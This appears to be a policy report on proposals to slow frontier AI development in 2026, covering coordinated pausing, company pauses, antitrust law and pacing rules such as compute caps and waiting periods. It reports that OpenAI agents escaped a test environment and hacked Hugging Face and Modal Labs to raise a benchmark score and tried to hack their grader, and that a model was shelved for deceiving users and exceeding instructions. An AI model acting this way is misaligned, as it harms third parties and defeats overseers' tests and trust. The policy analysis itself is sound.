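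In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, since the old policy led Anthropic to put stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse into effect in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. The companies kept their promises when doing so was manageable, but revised them before reaching the capability levels where keeping them might have meant stopping while competitors continued.

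### A joint pause, step by step

Alaga and Schuett had proposed a way round this in 2023, eleven days after Anthropic's first policy came out. Under their scheme, called coordinated pausing, a dangerous finding at one company stops the others as well, so the company that finds the danger does not fall behind by admitting it. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
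2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result, from the company itself, from a public announcement or through a third party, and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer isolates the model, tightens security against theft, studies why the model failed and tries to make it safer.
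5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
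| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, although it is the easiest to start. Money, prestige and national interest may outweigh public pressure, and a developer that tests its own models can run the tests in a way that keeps them below the threshold. A contract is firmer, but a company could still pay the fine and carry on, and the contract might conflict with antitrust law. They find the mutual auditor particularly promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. A legal requirement would put democratic institutions in charge, but they think it is less likely to happen than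 a contract.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme does not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail, or how similar two models must be for one failure to stop both. Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that the first threshold will be very hard to settle. If its own staff could not agree that a model had crossed a line, a competitor facing losses of billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to dispute such a finding. Alaga and Schuett note that companies lagging behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. One developer outside the scheme might also be enough to cause severe harm.

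### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI's framework contains a stronger promise than its clause about rivals. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. "Critical" means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

In August 2026 the company came close to that point with a model named Astra. A month earlier, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published this account, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. *OpenAI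 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

So a company can stop some of its training without waiting for its rivals. But the stop was partial and short. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the Critical level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed this and announced stronger safeguards for release. The model went on sale that month as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI writes the safeguards that end the halt, so it also controls how long the halt lasts. Anthropic and Google did not have to stop similar work during those weeks, though they would have had to under coordinated pausing.

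The next case attracted more attention but was less of a stop. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them.

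OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps, even though people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026). The decision shows that internal tests can block a launch even at a company in close competition.

OpenAI's cancelled release is much weaker evidence about whether companies would stop training. OpenAI had already trained the model, and cancelling the release did not prevent the company from using it in its own research. OpenAI had also released three other models the same month, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna. The company had a commercial reason to hold back, since customers do not want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a model that behaves well for customers but is dangerous to develop further.

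### The biologists' moratorium of 1974

Scientists have stopped dangerous work by agreement before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join the DNA of animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. They feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease.

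The moratorium held for about seven months, with no known breach. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into formal guidelines in 1976.

The pause lasted about as long as the one the Future of Life Institute wanted, so length does not explain why one held and the other never began. The number of participants does not explain it either, because the laboratories that had mastered the new technique, though few, probably outnumbered today's frontier AI developers.

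Waiting had very different consequences for the biologists than for AI developers. A biologist who held back risked losing a discovery to a rival, which is serious in a scientific career, but no company yet had a product to sell and no government thought its security depended on the result. The experiments on hold were a small part of biology, so laboratories had plenty of other work. Researchers also had good reason to expect a short pause, because the letter from Berg's group that asked for it also called for the conference.

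The NIH paid for much of the American research, and a scientist who ignored the moratorium risked losing funding and the respect of colleagues. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, who mostly reward them for moving faster.

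## The industry's turn towards a slower pace in 2026

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis did not sign the pause letter of 2023. Between June and September 2026 all three publicly supported slower development, and in November Anthropic postponed a training run. Few of the promises they and their companies made are binding.

### From June to September

In a June essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed down, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, by the legal researcher Felstead (2026), sets out the conditions. Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes.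 Expecting to slow down is weaker than promising to, and the offer required no action from Anthropic at the time because the means of verifying a pause did not exist.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. Nearly half of the names listed in late July were Anthropic employees. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, and did not commit their employers to anything.

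Fortune (2026) suggests that the careful wording may have reflected the political climate. In the previous two months, the Trump administration had restricted several frontier models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The government had shown that it could restrict a model's release, but it had not shown that it could restrict training.

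The attack on Hugging Face came to light the same month. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said afterwards that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Amodei was struck by how the agents worked together. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

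Amodei gave this incident as one of his two reasons for publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The other was how quickly AI was contributing to its own development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the endorsements followed within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

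The plan they endorsed has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors continuing access, close to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever others did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
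- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance.

The only firm commitment concerned the evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He also said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The four men agreed on a direction, but none named a speed, a date or a model that his company would hold back.

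### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia all signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should set up:

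1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training as well as after release, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

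The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty or penalty, although its text leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

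All four layers concern whether a company's precautions work, and none limits how fast it may train the next model. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included a promise to stop. The accord's main contribution to a slowdown is the outside auditor, because a later agreement on pace would need one.

### What evaluators inside a company can check

Anthropic began to carry out its own promise within a week of the essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. By mid-October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, were working inside Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update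 on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator.

Outside testers usually see a finished model, while evaluators inside the company can also watch it being trained, follow decisions about it and question staff. They can also compare the company's public and internal statements, as METR has already done. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

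The public statement was true, but "about 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Any speed limit on recursive self-improvement would depend on numbers like this one, and a company close to the limit would have an incentive to choose the more flattering description.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can remove confidential information before METR publishes them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended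 on that material.

Redaction does less damage to an agreement among rivals than it might seem to, because OpenAI could learn that Anthropic was keeping to a limit from a verdict by someone it trusted, without seeing Anthropic's research secrets. According to the race models, revealing exactly how close each company is could also make the others cut corners. But the verdict then rests almost entirely on the evaluator's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain.

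Embedded evaluators should be able to confirm some things easily, such as whether a planned pretraining run has started, but it is much harder to confirm whether a company took "adequate time" over safety, because nobody has defined the term. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access could also miss a project that only a few insiders know about. A team at one company learns nothing about the others, so a joint limit would need comparable teams at every frontier developer. Anthropic itself says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

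The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR's ties to the industry would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators who do similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that to end up applying to Anthropic. He draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

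METR's first report is some evidence against the bleakest version of this view. Most of its evaluators thought that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, and METR published this even though it was inconvenient for Anthropic, which was calling for a slower pace. The evaluators also disclosed how much they had been unable to show.

### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced three measures that Anthropic was taking without waiting for anyone else. It had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve capabilities. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

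*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and protection against theft than were in place at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how close the American companies are to each other. Smaller-scale research continued, so Lifland regards this kind of delay as minor.

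These measures go further than anything Anthropic offered in June because they do not depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic can reverse them whenever it likes. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its chips to post-training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. Embedded evaluators could better answer the question by comparing Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision with how it used its chips afterwards.

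Amodei's race to the top works partly through recruitment. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but adds that a company that leads to set an example also makes its rivals race harder to catch up. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

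The releases that autumn give no sign that rivals slowed down. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September and says stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before announcing its own restraint.

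Releases are an imperfect guide, because companies trained these models earlier, perhaps before anyone had endorsed Amodei's essay. A rival that put off its next pretraining run in December would have no gap in its releases until well into 2027. For now, Anthropic's delay is one company's decision, and if the others carried on as planned, they have gained some weeks on Anthropic.

### When slowing down together is illegal

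Antitrust law is an obstacle for companies that want to match one another's restraint. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without hearing the justification.

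A joint pause looks like a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell certain products. Felstead applied antitrust law to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett had proposed, and found that stronger commitments carry more risk. Felstead (2025) argued earlier, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage even joint safety testing.

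| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each slows down on its own | Low | There is no agreement |
| They test models together or share safety findings | Uncertain | They cooperate, but do not agree to hold back products |
| Each hires the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Medium | One company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| They sign a pact to pause, with checks and penalties | High | It resembles an ordinary agreement to limit output |
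| They all obey a law that requires a pause | Low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Clear triggers, notification, verification and penalties make a pact more likely to hold, but they also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that the pact exists. Cartels hold together in the same way, by detecting and punishing members who break the agreement.

Safety may not work as an antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it contradicted the Sherman Act's basic premise that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. Even so, a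 company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by state attorneys general even if federal authorities choose not to sue.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini brought such a case in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying users. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public exchange of 12 September, and that this reduced the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down on its own.

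They will have difficulty showing that there was an agreement at all. Public approval of an essay that sets no limit is weak evidence of an agreement, and the releases that followed weaken it further. A pact with real limits would be much easier to challenge.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable them. Congress has already exempted companies that share information about cyber threats from antitrust law, which offers a partial model. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead proposes a similar safe harbour for safety work. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also state in guidance that they would judge such cooperation by the rule of reason. They have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

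Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a broader exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that request more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits. In October, after companies had approached Congress and regulators, the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", or building barriers that keep out new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The accord did not solve the problem either, because a president's signature on a voluntary document cannot suspend the Sherman Act.

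Antitrust specialists also mostly oppose an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed experts, who most often answered that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance would help. One respondent said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A letter would give the companies some reassurance but would not prevent private suits like the one in California.

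### Sacks, Karpf and the investors

Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. If they did not, he wrote on the night of 12 September, it would show that they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to control it to its own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that its smaller competitors cannot afford.

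A company that slows down alone takes little antitrust risk, which supports his challenge. Anthropic has since met part of it, and OpenAI had already stopped some of its training in August. But a company that slows down too much on its own falls behind its rivals. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. In Gan's race model, rivals may even speed up when one company slows down. Companies can therefore sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to slow down much without one.

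Whether they are seeking regulatory capture depends on the rules they ask for. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Someone trying to shield a company from regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. But Anthropic already carries out many of the tests and audits he wants the government to require, so requiring them would cost its competitors more.

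Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but still does not want him deciding how fast AI development should go. He thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way. He would rather have public authorities enforce the law, and cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Amodei also wants governments to make evaluators compulsory, so the two disagree mainly about who should design the rules. The harder problem for Karpf is that the administration has declined to take on this role and the president tells companies to police themselves, so rejecting voluntary measures leaves nothing in their place until Congress or the states act.

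Karpf also charges that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic filed a draft for a stock offering in early June, The Decoder reports, the same month it offered to slow down. By late September, its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who buy at that price are paying for rapid growth, which a long pause would threaten. Anthropic chose a six-week delay despite this pressure, but that was a small test because its models were ahead at the time.

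OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its own offering. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The delay spares OpenAI the demands of the stock market for a while, but it still needs money. On the day of the White House Accord, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

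## Four designs for a slower pace and the delay each would buy

The AI leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 did not define one. Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026) that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. He expects the speed of AI to alarm politicians eventually. If nobody has worked out a careful method by then, he thinks they will choose a blunt one, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

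By early December, forecasters and company scientists had described several rules in some detail. A government or an industry agreement could cap the share of compute used to make models more capable, or require a delay before each new model is used for research. It could also limit pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, or allow further training only after a company meets certain safety conditions.

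### A cap on research compute

The AI Futures Project favours the cap. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would start by having each company account for all the compute it uses, in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also lists the code, the datasets and any AI agent that started it. For inference, it lists the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.
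2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how many chips were idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and its likely error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
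4. An independent auditor verifies the figures.

Only then would a cap apply. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
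| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts as capabilities work, so the company's total falls from 66% to 20%. That is still above the 15% cap for which Larsen and Dean estimate a delay.

Under the cap, the company keeps all its chips and has over two and a half times as much compute for paying customers, which makes it easier to win support for a cap than for a pause. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from research to inference, and that David Sacks has made a similar argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to monitor that allocation, but it has not accepted a cap.

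A binding cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat, and Larsen and Dean concede on the website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that their basic audit could not withstand that incentive. They think auditors could hold the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap. They worry most about research on outside compute that never enters the log and capabilities work under another label, either of which could happen without anyone telling an outright lie. They want companies to report the figures in financial disclosures or another channel where a false report carries liability.

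Even an honest company would find it hard to label its jobs. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and admit they have no crisp definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade. They reject this option because it would prevent companies from using their remaining compute for safety research, and because outside access to models, which would also count, spreads information about what the models can do. Their own definition exempts narrow safety work and narrow product development, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They suggest dropping the exemptions if these prove too hard to judge.

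Overcounting would make research that improves both safety and usefulness, such as work on following instructions, compete for the same 15% as research into raw capability. A company under a tight cap might cut the safety-relevant work first.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking compute for safety research from customers rather than from capabilities research. In the baseline case, doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result for the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. But Gan assumes a regulator who limits how long any capability may be delayed, so the result has little bearing on a rule whose purpose is delay.

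### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's preferred speed limit restricts what a company does with its newest model and does not limit compute. For the first 60 to 90 days, the company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a short trial of the same idea.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule might operate. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It sends an auditor a hash of each one it wants to use, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact parameters. Staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ends. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some faults, such as those that appear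 when many agents work together, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

Training would continue during the wait. If the rule stopped training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused.

Someone must decide which models are "significantly" more capable. In annawang's version, the rule covers a new family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. A developer who wrongly denies this is penalized. A company could still try to advance in steps small enough to avoid the rule.

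An auditor would also have to know what is running on all the company's chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two ways a company could get around a waiting period. It could have its public model do AI research outside the company and then bring the results back in, or it could use a rival's public model for its own research. Lifland concludes that a waiting period needs much the same compute records as a cap.

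*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes requiring a company to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Millions of users would find faults that internal tests miss. But a company that considered a model too dangerous to release could never use it to build the next one, so it would be tempted to release the model too early. Rivals could also use the released model for their own research from the first day, unless the 90-day wait applied to them too.

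### A limit on pretraining loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. Suppose a model gave the three tokens that came next in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, here ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69.

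In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. As a first step, he published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

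Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Because a lower loss means a better model, a limit on loss would be a minimum. One possible condition for crossing the limits is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

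He has four reservations of his own, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists and answers. Companies' figures are hard to compare, and a given loss does not correspond to any particular danger that a test could reveal. The measure also misses progress made after pretraining. Finally, some text is impossible to predict, so the loss has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Not knowing the floor, or which loss is dangerous, makes it hard to choose when to stop, but they believe the time to slow down is now anyway.

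Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that loss per token is hard to compare between developers because Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one splits the passage into 10 tokens, its loss per token is 1.2. If the other splits it into 15, its loss per token is 0.8, so it looks closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

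Progress after pretraining is the more serious problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published his company's loss curve, but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives more examples. Three successive Claude Sonnet models with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

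Anthropic also fears that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. It would prefer to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone would be enough to turn today's pretrained models into an AI that fully automates AI research.

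A developer could also make its loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, which makes its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler trick or disagree with the company about whether a new training method was a trick. Pachocki does not say who would judge. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit as a first standard that others could improve.

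### Safety conditions for further training

Under the fourth design, a company may move on to a more capable model once it has shown it can handle the risks. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would then test the models, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. Leicht calls such requirements safety gates.

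A gate delays only the companies that have not met its safety condition, and they earn permission to proceed by doing safety work. No single figure can be given for the delay because it depends on how hard the condition is to meet. A company that completes its safeguards on schedule would lose no time, while one that needs a scientific breakthrough might wait for years.

It is hard to judge whether a company has passed. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but sees no way to avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Anthropic had this problem when its biological tests were inconclusive. Larsen and colleagues consider a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough, easier to game than a loss limit, which at least involves a number. Pachocki's proposal also includes a gate, since developers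 would stop at a set loss and continue when they reached a safety milestone.

Gates also require a regulator to enforce a stop. If a company fails a gate, someone has to confirm that none of its data centres is running the prohibited training. Lifland therefore thinks even rules about safeguards usually need verified compute records.

### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay several of these rules would cause. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to extend the estimates to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

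| Rule | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
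| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

The model simulates recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems find better algorithms and so speed up later research. An intelligence explosion is the steep acceleration that occurs once AI does most of that research. In the model, compute grows on a fixed path regardless of AI progress.

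Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied on METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. They now expect AI research to be fully automated in 2027. They consider it fully automated roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

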